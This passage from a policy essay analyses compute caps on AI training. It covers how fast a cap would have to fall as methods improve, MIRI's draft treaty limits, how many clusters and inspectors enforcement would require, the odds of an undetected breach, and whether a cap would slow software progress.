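Dividing the forecast by the current ratio of 2.75 models per developer gives about 60 developers above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028, and about 30 above 10^26. Those figures are probably too high, because the ratio should rise as established companies keep adding models. Extending the rate at which new developers arrive gives lower estimates. Twelve developers passed 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years, or about five a year. At that rate there would be about 30 by the end of 2028, and about 20 above 10^26, counting from Grok-3's release in February 2025. So far, developers have passed 10^26 FLOP at roughly this pace. Two or three did so in the ten months after Grok-3's release, compared with three that passed 10^25 in the ten months after GPT-4's.

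The number of countries with models above a threshold is likely to grow more slowly than the number of models. Even at a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which far more developers can reach, over half of the models Epoch AI knew of in September 2025 came from the United States and a quarter from China. The EU had 45 models and the United Kingdom 41.

The world has enough chips for many more developers than this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The chips outside those five companies would then be equivalent to more than 5 million H100s. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, so those chips could in principle support over 150 such runs at once. But most are busy with other work, and many sit in clusters too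 small for a run of that size.

The number of models can also grow without any new developers. Epoch AI calculates that one company with the equivalent of a million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time.

Counting by compute also leaves out some of the developers who matter most under a capability ceiling. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus trained strong models with less than 10^25 FLOP, and none of them is among the 12.

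## Whether a cap has to be lowered over time

A compute cap of 10^25 FLOP would not have stopped DeepSeek, Moonshot or the Swiss institutes from training capable models. If legislators want a cap to hold a capability ceiling, they have to lower it as methods improve. A cap that matches the ceiling when it takes effect, F_0, has to fall after t years to

F_t = F_0 ÷ a^t

where a is again the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Cheaper chips make no difference here, because they change the price of an operation and not the number of operations needed to reach the ceiling.

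Suppose the ceiling is whatever 10^26 FLOP can achieve with today's methods. The table gives the cap in FLOP that corresponds to this ceiling, using rates of 3× and 6× a year for the leader and 10× a year for the follower.

| Years after the cap takes effect | 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
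| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 10^22 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 10^20 |

A run at the starting cap would take 10,000 H100s about 117 days at full speed. If the cap were lowered by a factor of 3 each year, after three years about 370 H100s could complete the largest lawful run in the same time. If it were lowered by a factor of 10 each year, 16 H100s could do so in about 73 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, each run would take two and a half times as long. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and inspectors would have trouble finding a cluster that small.

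Which column applies depends on whether existing models exceed the cap. Several developers have already trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP, so followers can learn from stronger models, and the 10× column is probably the best guide. If legislators instead set the cap above the training compute of every existing model, nobody could copy a model that had passed it, and legislators could lower the cap at the leader's slower rate.

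They would also have to know that rate, and errors in it compound each year. The Epoch AI essay on software progress gave a range of 2× to 50× a year. Offsetting those rates for three years would lower the cap to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the low rate and 8 × 10^20 FLOP at the high rate. A single H100 could perform 8 × 10^20 FLOP in nine days. If a government cut the cap 3× a year while the true rate was 10×, the largest lawful run after three years would match a run of 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP with the original methods, or 37 times the intended ceiling.

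A government that revised the cap once a year would have to set it at the level needed at the end of that year. For most of the year, the cap would therefore forbid some runs that could not have passed the ceiling.

### Who would lower it

The idea of lowering a compute cap over time predates most estimates of how fast it would need to fall. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an end to large training runs and a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. He wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years" to make up for more efficient training.

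Governments have given officials the power to revise compute thresholds, though not for the purpose of lowering a cap over time. Executive Order 14110 told the US Commerce Secretary to update its thresholds regularly, and the EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the Act's thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide mechanism to pause AI development, recommends that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits.

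These revisions could well be upward. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as aimed at the frontier models of the day, so the Commission would have to raise its threshold as training runs grew. Regulators might also raise a threshold because they learn that the models above it are harmless, or because falling costs bring more small developers above it, for whom the duties are a heavier burden. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as is growth in the number of people able and willing to misuse AI. Heim and Koessler conclude that the right direction is not obvious, which is fair for a reporting rule, but a cap meant to hold a ceiling on capability has to come down unless regulators decide that the ceiling was too low.

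Legislators could make the reductions automatic. Heim and Koessler describe thresholds that move by rule, for example by staying a factor of ten below the largest run to date. A law could similarly divide a cap by a set number each year. The burden of winning a vote would then fall on people who want to keep the cap high rather than on those who want to lower it.

### MIRI's limits and the reasons for them

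MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for a cap, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it beforehand, open its code and data to inspection, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

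People may keep using models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, but they may not put more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training into them. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so governments could not withdraw them but might still prevent large improvements. The limit is strict, since fine-tuning a 10^26 FLOP model with 1% of its pre-training compute would take 10^24 FLOP, ten times what the treaty allows.

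MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these numbers and says nobody knows how much compute would be enough to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Companies use experiments with small models to predict a large model's error in guessing text, but researchers would still have to connect that error to dangerous abilities. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI calls its 10^24 FLOP limit a gamble that this much compute is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins.

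MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence. It expects the dangerous level of capability to be above today's best models, but by an unknown margin, so it would cap new models well below the frontier as a precaution. It considers existing models safe in this respect, but possibly close to dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models give novices substantial help in making biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

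Delay is another reason to set a low cap. MIRI assumed that a treaty would take one to two years to come into effect, and that methods would keep improving in the meantime. If they improved 3× a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would match one of 9 × 10^24 with the original methods. At 10× a year, it would match one of 10^26, and at the 20× that Scher has forecast for catch-up progress, one of 4 × 10^26, almost the size of Grok 4's training run. A cap that MIRI set far below the frontier could therefore allow models about as capable as the frontier models of the year it was chosen. Benchmark scores probably overstate how far small models have caught up, so the cap may weaken less than this. But methods have kept improving since MIRI published the draft in late 2025, and no government appears to have adopted anything like it.

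MIRI also considered what inspectors could enforce. The treaty would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. With 8-bit arithmetic and half of peak speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily but would have to run the cluster for years to break the ban. MIRI wanted the approval level high enough that hobbyists would not pass it by accident.

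Scher and colleagues cite arms control treaties as precedents. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits low enough that the signatories had to scrap warships. These precedents support putting numerical limits in treaties, including limits below what countries already have. They give less support to a fixed FLOP limit, because 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year, while the size of a 150-kiloton explosion doesn't change.

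The treaty lets officials change the cap, but MIRI relies mainly on stopping improvements in training methods. The treaty would ban research that greatly raises the capability of general-purpose models or greatly reduces the compute needed to train them. Inspectors would also check that approved runs use only techniques on an official list. Scher and colleagues consider such bans a bad idea in most fields but see no alternative here. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, inspectors would have to check clusters a third as large every year to give the same assurance, and eventually home computers. Sudden advances worry them more, because a gradual fall at least gives warning. They cite the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2×, or about two years of ordinary progress. A cap lowered on a fixed yearly schedule would be far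 too high after an advance of that size.

The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either government could therefore restore the higher cap by withholding approval.

### The case for leaving the number alone

Scharre saw a good case for keeping the executive order's threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The Biden administration chose that number, about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, because nobody knew what models of that size could do. It had no evidence of a particular hazard at that scale. If such models turned out to be harmless, or if society learned to protect itself, it might not matter that more actors could match them with less compute. If they proved dangerous, for example by helping people develop biological weapons, he thought the threshold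 might have to fall. He estimated that 10^24 FLOP in 2028 would achieve what 10^26 did in 2024, though the rate of progress he used gives nearly 2 × 10^24.

His argument for a fixed number concerns a later period. He expected the largest runs to reach 10^28 FLOP by the late 2020s, and he expected algorithms to need about five more years of improvement before a run of 10^26 FLOP could match them. A threshold still at 10^26 would then cover the developers who were making those later, more dangerous abilities more widely accessible. It would affect few others, because he expected few actors to be able to afford a run of that size before 2030.

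So far, the largest runs have not moved as far ahead as he expected, since Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026. A threshold of 10^26 would also not have covered Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched Grok 4's score with far less training compute than that.

Scharre was also writing about a duty to notify the government. A fixed cap used as a ban would slow progress without stopping it. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had grown about 4× a year since 2010. Combined with software progress of 3× a year, that is equivalent to compute growing 12× a year. Under a fixed cap, only software progress would continue, and an advance equivalent to 1,000 times as much compute would take 6.3 years instead of 2.8. The cap would gain less time if the largest runs have stopped growing so fast, as the record up to mid-2026 suggests. Someone who mainly wants more time for safety research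 might accept a fixed cap, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate software progress, but someone who believes that a particular level of ability would be catastrophic could not accept it.

### What a low cap would forbid

A falling cap would soon affect developers whom few people consider dangerous. If it fell 10× a year from 10^26 FLOP, a run the size of the Swiss model Apertus would become illegal in the second year and one the size of EngGPT2 in the fourth. More than 300 models had passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biology tools generally use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a cap low enough to cover them would apply to many laboratories.

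According to Heim and Koessler, one advantage of compute thresholds is that they mostly affect companies rich enough to bear the burden. A low cap loses that advantage because it also affects companies with less money. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that extreme controls on compute could also invade privacy, leak commercial secrets, harm the economy and concentrate power.

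MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would waste a lot of value. Its draft treaty allows exemptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, some of which could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The exemptions would help a hospital's supplier more than a university studying general-purpose models, because the treaty is meant to limit general ability.

One commenter on MIRI's post predicts that the proposed ban will meet political resistance because it starts far below the levels at which European and Californian law treat a model as a special risk. Another says that what governments can actually enforce should be a central consideration. This second commenter thinks 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough for a superintelligence, and would look for a plan that doesn't depend on a cap that low because no government could realistically enforce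 one. A cap that started at 10^26 FLOP and was lowered 10× a year would reach 10^20 after six years. At 3× a year, it would take between twelve and thirteen.

### Whether compute is too loose a guide

Other critics object to tying such a severe rule to compute at all. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The paper adds that developers can make a model more dangerous without more training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. They can also distil a stronger model or fine-tune an existing one.

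Lowering the cap each year answers only part of this criticism. It accounts for average progress in training, but the cap still can't separate a harmless model from a dangerous one of the same size, and it doesn't count the compute a model uses after training. A cap would use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute is too poor a proxy for risk to be used that way.

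Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what compute thresholds are for. They also doubt that post-training can lift a small model past one pre-trained with vastly more compute, partly because some of the techniques work better on large models. Regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements in post-training. This is a good defence of a threshold that selects models for testing but a weaker defence of a cap, and Kimi K2.5's results suggest that the margin would have to be wider. MIRI's defence depends on its research ban, since it expects compute to track ability reasonably well while the ban keeps algorithms from improving. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends the use of compute on the ground that tests of a model's abilities can't cover every danger.

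Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, questions whether pre-training will remain the main source of new capabilities. He cites reports that the largest runs at several leading companies had disappointing results, perhaps because good training text was running short. The companies were turning to reasoning models instead. He argues that if pre-training reached a limit, demand for the best training chips might fall and newcomers could catch up. Regulators would then face many more companies, all looking for improvements that pre-training compute does not measure. He acknowledges that some new form of scaling might restore the large companies' lead.

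Caputo was writing about a technical limit, but a legal cap would give developers the same reason to look elsewhere for improvements. MIRI's limit on post-training would close off one alternative, but the draft treaty does not limit how much compute people use to run existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that a method that made much better use of that compute would be a major risk to the agreement. They add that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than controls on training.

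## What more actors do to the work of monitoring

A compute cap works only if somebody checks that people obey it. The monitoring burden is the number of sites, chips and training runs an enforcer must check, together with the cost of checking them. It grows when the cap is lowered, because smaller clusters can then exceed it, and when computation gets cheaper, because more actors can afford a large enough cluster. Inspectors then have more sites to visit, more governments to deal with, and more people to clear who use the same kinds of machines lawfully.

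### How many sites are large enough

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed takes about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 FLOP. In the same time, 1,000 H100s perform 10^25 and 100 perform 10^24. Each tenfold cut in the cap therefore means an enforcer must watch clusters a tenth as large.

Nobody publishes a complete list of AI clusters, so their number has to be estimated from indirect evidence, such as counts of data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. The number that could power 1,000 H100s must lie somewhere between the two. These figures include data centres without AI chips, probably miss some Chinese and company-owned sites, and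 are three years old.

The other source is the stock of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. If each counted as one H100 and every cluster had exactly 10,000, there would be about 2,000 clusters, which is an upper limit. Real clusters vary widely in size, and Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 700,000 H100s.

Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters greatly outnumber large ones. In a simple version, every tenfold band of sizes holds the same number of chips. The number of clusters with at least x H100s is then roughly

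N(x) ≈ S ÷ (x × ln(M ÷ m))

where S is the stock of chips, M the largest cluster and m the smallest one counted. With 20 million chips and clusters of 16 to 700,000, this comes to about 1.9 million divided by x.

| H100s in the cluster | Run it could finish in nine and a half months | Data centres of any kind, 2023 | Estimated AI clusters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 335–1,325 | 180 | 2,000 |
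| 1,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 1,325–30,000 | 1,900 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 10^24 FLOP | 10,000–30,000 | 19,000 | 200,000 |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | – | 50,000–120,000 | 1.3 million |

The estimate for 1,000 H100s agrees fairly well with an actual count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists 389 confirmed clusters that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each had at least 1% of the computing power of the largest cluster of its time, which meant about 350 H100s in 2019 and 1,000 or more by 2025. The whole data set covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, so a complete count might find 2,000 to 4,000 clusters. This scaling is crude because the coverage is very uneven. The data cover 43% of Meta's capacity, less than 4% of Google's own chips, and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation*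 (2025).

The formula probably overestimates the number of small clusters. It puts about 3.4 million chips in clusters of 16 to 100, although five large companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and presumably keep most of it in large data centres. If only 1 million chips were in clusters that small, there would be about 30,000 of them, and the total above 16 H100s would be closer to 50,000 than 120,000. The estimate for 100 H100s may also be too high, unless many owners share buildings.

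The stock is also growing quickly. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip shipments, puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s, or 65.5% of a total of about 4.5 million. A year at that pace would nearly double the stock. If the stock doubled every year and the mix of cluster sizes stayed the same, the number of clusters able to exceed a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP would rise from 180 to about 720 in two years. If legislators also cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year to keep the same capability ceiling, the number would reach about 6,500, or about 72,000 if they cut it to a tenth each year.

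All these counts depend on each run staying on one site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that if developers learned to spread large runs over many sites, inspectors would have to monitor much smaller sites.

### More countries and more lawful owners

At a high cap, most of the monitoring would be in the United States and China, which have about 75% and 15% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data. Companies own about 80% of the total. A government able to inspect the largest American and Chinese companies could monitor most of the world's large training capacity.

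That will change as other governments build large computing clusters. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 GH200 chips, more than twice as many as Switzerland's Alps, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes the EU's plan for 19 "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, and five larger sites. A single factory with 25,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in under four months. Each host country would have to admit inspectors or persuade other governments that its own inspectors were reliable.

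A threshold of 100 H100s would cover ordinary academic machines. The same index lists university and national computing centres in Illinois, France and Singapore with 350 to 440 older chips, equivalent to roughly 110 to 140 H100s if they are A100s. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty says that a well-funded university laboratory has about 16 H100s, which is the treaty's monitoring limit.

An enforcer who wanted to verify the use of tens of AI chips would also have to account for consumers who own gaming hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s.

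Nearly all these owners would be innocent, but clearing them would take work. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of lawful clusters each year, it would raise about two false alarms a year among clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, 19 among those of 1,000 or more, 190 among those of 100 or more, and between 500 and 1,200 among those of 16 or more. Each false alarm would require a visit or an investigation, and an understaffed enforcer might come to treat most alarms as noise.

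Measuring total compute use would not reveal a hidden training run. If the world's 20 million chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for a year, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 0.04% of that, and a run of 10^24 is 0.0004%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes more generally that a small share of all AI compute could fall within the margin of error of the monitoring equipment. Monitors therefore have to check individual sites or chips.

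### The chance that somebody gets through

Suppose each of N able actors has a probability p of breaking the cap in a given year without the enforcer finding out in time. If the actors behave independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor independently has a 1% chance per year of breaching the cap undetected, the chance of at least one undetected breach in a year is about 10% for 10 actors, 26% for 30 and 63% for 100. Over five years, it rises to 39% for 10 actors and 78% for 30.

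The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has data from which to estimate it. It combines the chance that an actor tries, a, with the chance that the enforcer catches the attempt, d:

p = a × (1 − d)

If 5% of actors try to exceed the cap each year and the enforcer catches 80% of them, each actor's chance p of exceeding it uncaught is 1%. To keep P, the chance that at least one actor succeeds, at about 10% with 100 actors instead of 10, the enforcer would have to reduce p to about 0.1%. If 5% of actors still tried each year, it would have to catch 98% of attempts instead of 80%. With the same staff, it would probably catch less than 80%, because inspectors could visit each actor only a tenth as often.

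The formula fails if actors differ in their chance of breaching the cap undetected. Newly able actors would mostly be universities and ordinary companies with little reason to risk prosecution. If 10 of 100 actors have a 1% chance of an undetected breach and the other 90 have a 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one such breach is 17%, compared with 63% if all 100 have a 1% chance. Counting able actors therefore overstates the danger unless some newcomers are as willing to break the cap as existing actors.

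The independence assumption also fails if the same event affects everyone. A monitoring device used at every site might turn out to have a fault, or a new algorithm could suddenly make small clusters dangerous. Suppose p is 0.1% in nine years out of ten and 9.1% in the tenth, averaging 1%. With 100 actors, the probability of at least one breach in a randomly chosen year falls from 63% under independence to 19%. In the bad year, however, a breach is almost certain, and on average nine actors would succeed. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of any breach and understates the chance of many at once.

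Actors also affect one another. If the enforcer catches and punishes one, others may give up. If one gets away with it and releases its model, others gain the ability without a large run of their own. For a government trying to hold a capability ceiling, the chance of at least one breach therefore matters most. A government that only wants to slow progress can tolerate an occasional breach, so it would care more about the expected number of breaches, N × p, which rises from 0.1 a year with 10 actors to 1 a year with 100.

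### What drives the cost of each tool

The work of registering chips grows with the number of chips. MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to list the type, quantity, location and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above its limit, and to update the list every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip. A register of twenty million entries would be small compared with the vehicle registers many countries keep, and the number of entries doesn't change when the cap falls. But someone still has to check that the entries are true, and that work grows with the number of sites.

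Random checks could confirm entries more cheaply than full inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, which a chip busy with an undeclared run would be too slow to answer. If every check on a misused chip exposed it, an enforcer would need about 6,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 misused chips among 20 million. With only 100 misused chips, it would need about 600,000. The cost of random checks therefore rises as the cap falls, even if the total number of chips stays the same, because a run can exceed a lower cap with fewer chips.

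Checking cloud customers costs more as their number grows, but the cloud companies do most of the checking, and the enforcer audits them. When Belfield wrote, American rules required US companies to report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers. Belfield proposes adding anonymised reports of how customers use the chips. Five companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so a few audits would cover most large jobs. The smaller jobs that a low cap would forbid could run at many more companies. ViaBandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3* (2026), an industry index, lists 588 operators that offer GPUs, 339 of which offer H100s. Some resell other companies' machines, so the number of separate data centres is probably smaller.

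Inspection costs grow with the number of sites. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. At the same ratio, monitoring every cluster of at least 10,000 H100s would take about 360 inspectors. Monitoring every cluster of at least 1,000 would take 3,800, and every cluster of at least 100 would take 38,000.

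The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. By the formula above, the world has about 700 AI clusters with at least 2,700 H100s. An agency that could monitor that many sites could therefore watch every cluster able to exceed a cap of about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming no secret run lasts longer than nine and a half months. Its inspectors might have to visit more often than the IAEA's, though, because software can change what a chip is doing within minutes.

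MIRI would reduce the number of sites by requiring owners of clusters below 1,000 H100s to move their chips to larger, monitored facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. This replaces a recurring cost per site with a one-time cost per chip, but inconveniences thousands of owners. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth and above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for those between 16 and 100, although the treaty text gives governments only 120 days for all of them. That gap suggests they are much less certain of finding small clusters.

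Devices built into chips might eventually replace many inspectors. The main costs would be designing them once and then fitting them to each chip, so the number of sites would matter much less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions secure enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop, and they saw no significant progress in the year after that estimate. They think governments that already knew where existing chips were could fit the devices to them in another one to two years.

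Satellite pictures cost about the same whatever the cap is, but they are less useful when the cap is lower. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program for recognising data centres. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, although smelters, cryptocurrency miners and large hospitals also have loads that size. A load of 0.1 megawatts is typical of mid-sized commercial customers, of which there are millions. Every unexplained load would need a follow-up, so the cost of these tools depends on how many innocent sites look suspicious.

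Protecting whistleblowers costs little at any cap. An agency needs a confidential way to report, legal protection for those who use it, and staff to investigate the reports, and only the staff needs to grow with the number of actors. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size above 16 H100s, but only somewhat useful to a government looking for clusters on its own territory. A small cluster may have only two or three people who could come forward, far fewer than a large data centre.

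### Tracking chips instead of actors

Defenders of a cap reply that an enforcer need not watch every actor, because every actor needs chips and very few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, five designers account for the large majority of global AI computing capacity. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories make all the processors for AI chips, though he calls this speculative. Belfield notes that the goods subject to nuclear export controls have 6 to 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the production of AI chips have one to three.

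An enforcer can record every new chip at the factory, which solves part of the monitoring problem because the number of factories doesn't grow when the cap falls or when more actors can afford a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips works at any cap. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated, with the five large companies' share of the world's AI compute rising from 63% in early 2024 to about 71% at the end of 2025.

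Even with a register of new chips, someone still has to check what the owners do with them. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that this gets more expensive as more actors become able to exceed the cap, even if each chip stays in a monitored building. The reply also depends on how many of the existing chips an enforcer can account for.

**Chips already sold.** Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and grouped the remaining 3.4 million under smaller companies and unknown owners. It had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips. A government could trace more of them, because it can demand sales records and send inspectors. But even 1 million chips missing from a register could support 100 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 10,000 runs of 10^24.

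Epoch AI's notes on its sales data give a typical chip lifespan of three to six years. If a fifth of the unregistered chips failed or became useless each year, the number of forbidden runs they could support under a fixed cap would also fall by a fifth each year. Under a capability ceiling the number would rise, because the compute needed for each run would fall faster than the stock of chips. With software progress of 3× a year, the remaining chips could support 2.4 times as many forbidden runs each year as the year before. An enforcer of a capability ceiling therefore has to find the old chips and can't just wait for them to wear out, as an enforcer of a fixed cap can.

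**Second-hand chips.** A chip register is easiest to keep when a manufacturer sells thousands of chips to one cloud company. Each resale adds a transaction to record, and the buyers tend to be smaller. MIRI's draft would require governments to treat broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it suggests that governments offer to buy old chips. For chips outside large clusters, however, it asks only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a wide range that shows how poorly past resales have been tracked.

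The 2026 shortage has probably helped monitoring by keeping old H100s with the companies that already rented them. If rents fall later in the decade, many of these chips could pass to smaller owners just as more actors become able to afford a training run at the cap.

China's reliance on its own chips is growing quickly. Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. That was about 3% of the total, but enough for 13 clusters of 10,000. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Nvidia says it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and the research firm TrendForce projects that domestic suppliers will take about half of China's high-end market in 2026. The same article places Huawei's 950PR chip between the H100 and the H200 in performance.

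If China joined an agreement, inspectors could monitor its factories the same way they would monitor Taiwan's. MIRI's draft would halt AI chip production at any factory that inspectors could not track. If China stayed out, a register run by the United States and its allies would miss a growing share of the world's chips. Those chips would belong to China, which has the second-largest number of AI clusters.

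A falling cap would eventually weaken control over chip production as well. If a forbidden run needed less compute, older and simpler chips would be enough for it, and more factories can make those. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that this will matter in the next few years. They expect enforcers to lose the ability to find small existing clusters well before simpler factories become a problem.

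## Whether a cap would itself slow the fall in costs

The rates of improvement used so far come from years in which AI companies could train models of any size and spent more on them each year. A compute cap would limit the size of models and might also stop the growth in spending. This could slow the fall in costs, which would make the cap easier to maintain. But the cap could also speed up the fall by shifting money, chips and researchers towards getting more out of smaller runs.

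### Chips without the largest runs

A cap would leave most uses of AI chips lawful. Kumar and Manning assume that training models for release takes 30–40% of AI compute. Under their rule for run sizes, about 90% of that goes to runs within a factor of ten of the largest. A cap at a tenth of the largest planned run would therefore free roughly 27–36% of the world's AI compute. The chips' owners could rent them out, run finished models on them or use them for experiments.

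Companies running coding agents could not find enough chips in 2026, and in a similar year they would probably take up much of the surplus. If demand for chips were weaker, chip rents would fall. A one-off fall of 44%, the size of the drop between 2023 and 2025, would let newcomers afford a training run at a fixed cap about a year and a half sooner.

Over a longer period, a cap could slow progress in chips. Developers who can't train larger models might order fewer chips, leaving chip makers with less money and less incentive to develop the next generation quickly. If growth in price-performance fell from 49% a year to 22%, an actor with $10 million would wait 13.6 years instead of 6.8 to afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. A slowdown that large seems unlikely while running models and doing experiments make up most chip demand. It would be more likely if the law also restricted chip production, as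 MIRI's draft treaty could. Such a law would also keep many of the freed chips away from newcomers.

### Software progress and the supply of experiments

Software progress might depend on compute too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model of this:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of training methods and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times that rate. If the growth rate of all research compute halves, the growth rate of capability halves too.

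The model measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of software task that a system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. If compute follows that path, the model predicts a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

A cap on the size of single runs would not limit E, so in this model software would keep improving at its old rate. A cap that counted experiments towards each project's total, or a freeze on chip production, could limit E. Suppose experimental compute had been growing 4× a year and software improving 3× a year. If experimental compute then stopped growing, the equation gives a total software gain over three years of about 3.7× with λ = 1, or 5.9× with λ = 0.5, compared with 27× at the old rate.

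The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test whether experiments lead to better methods. The model also assumes that a shortage of researchers never holds up progress, which rules out a large speed-up from AI systems doing research.

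### Which advances needed large runs

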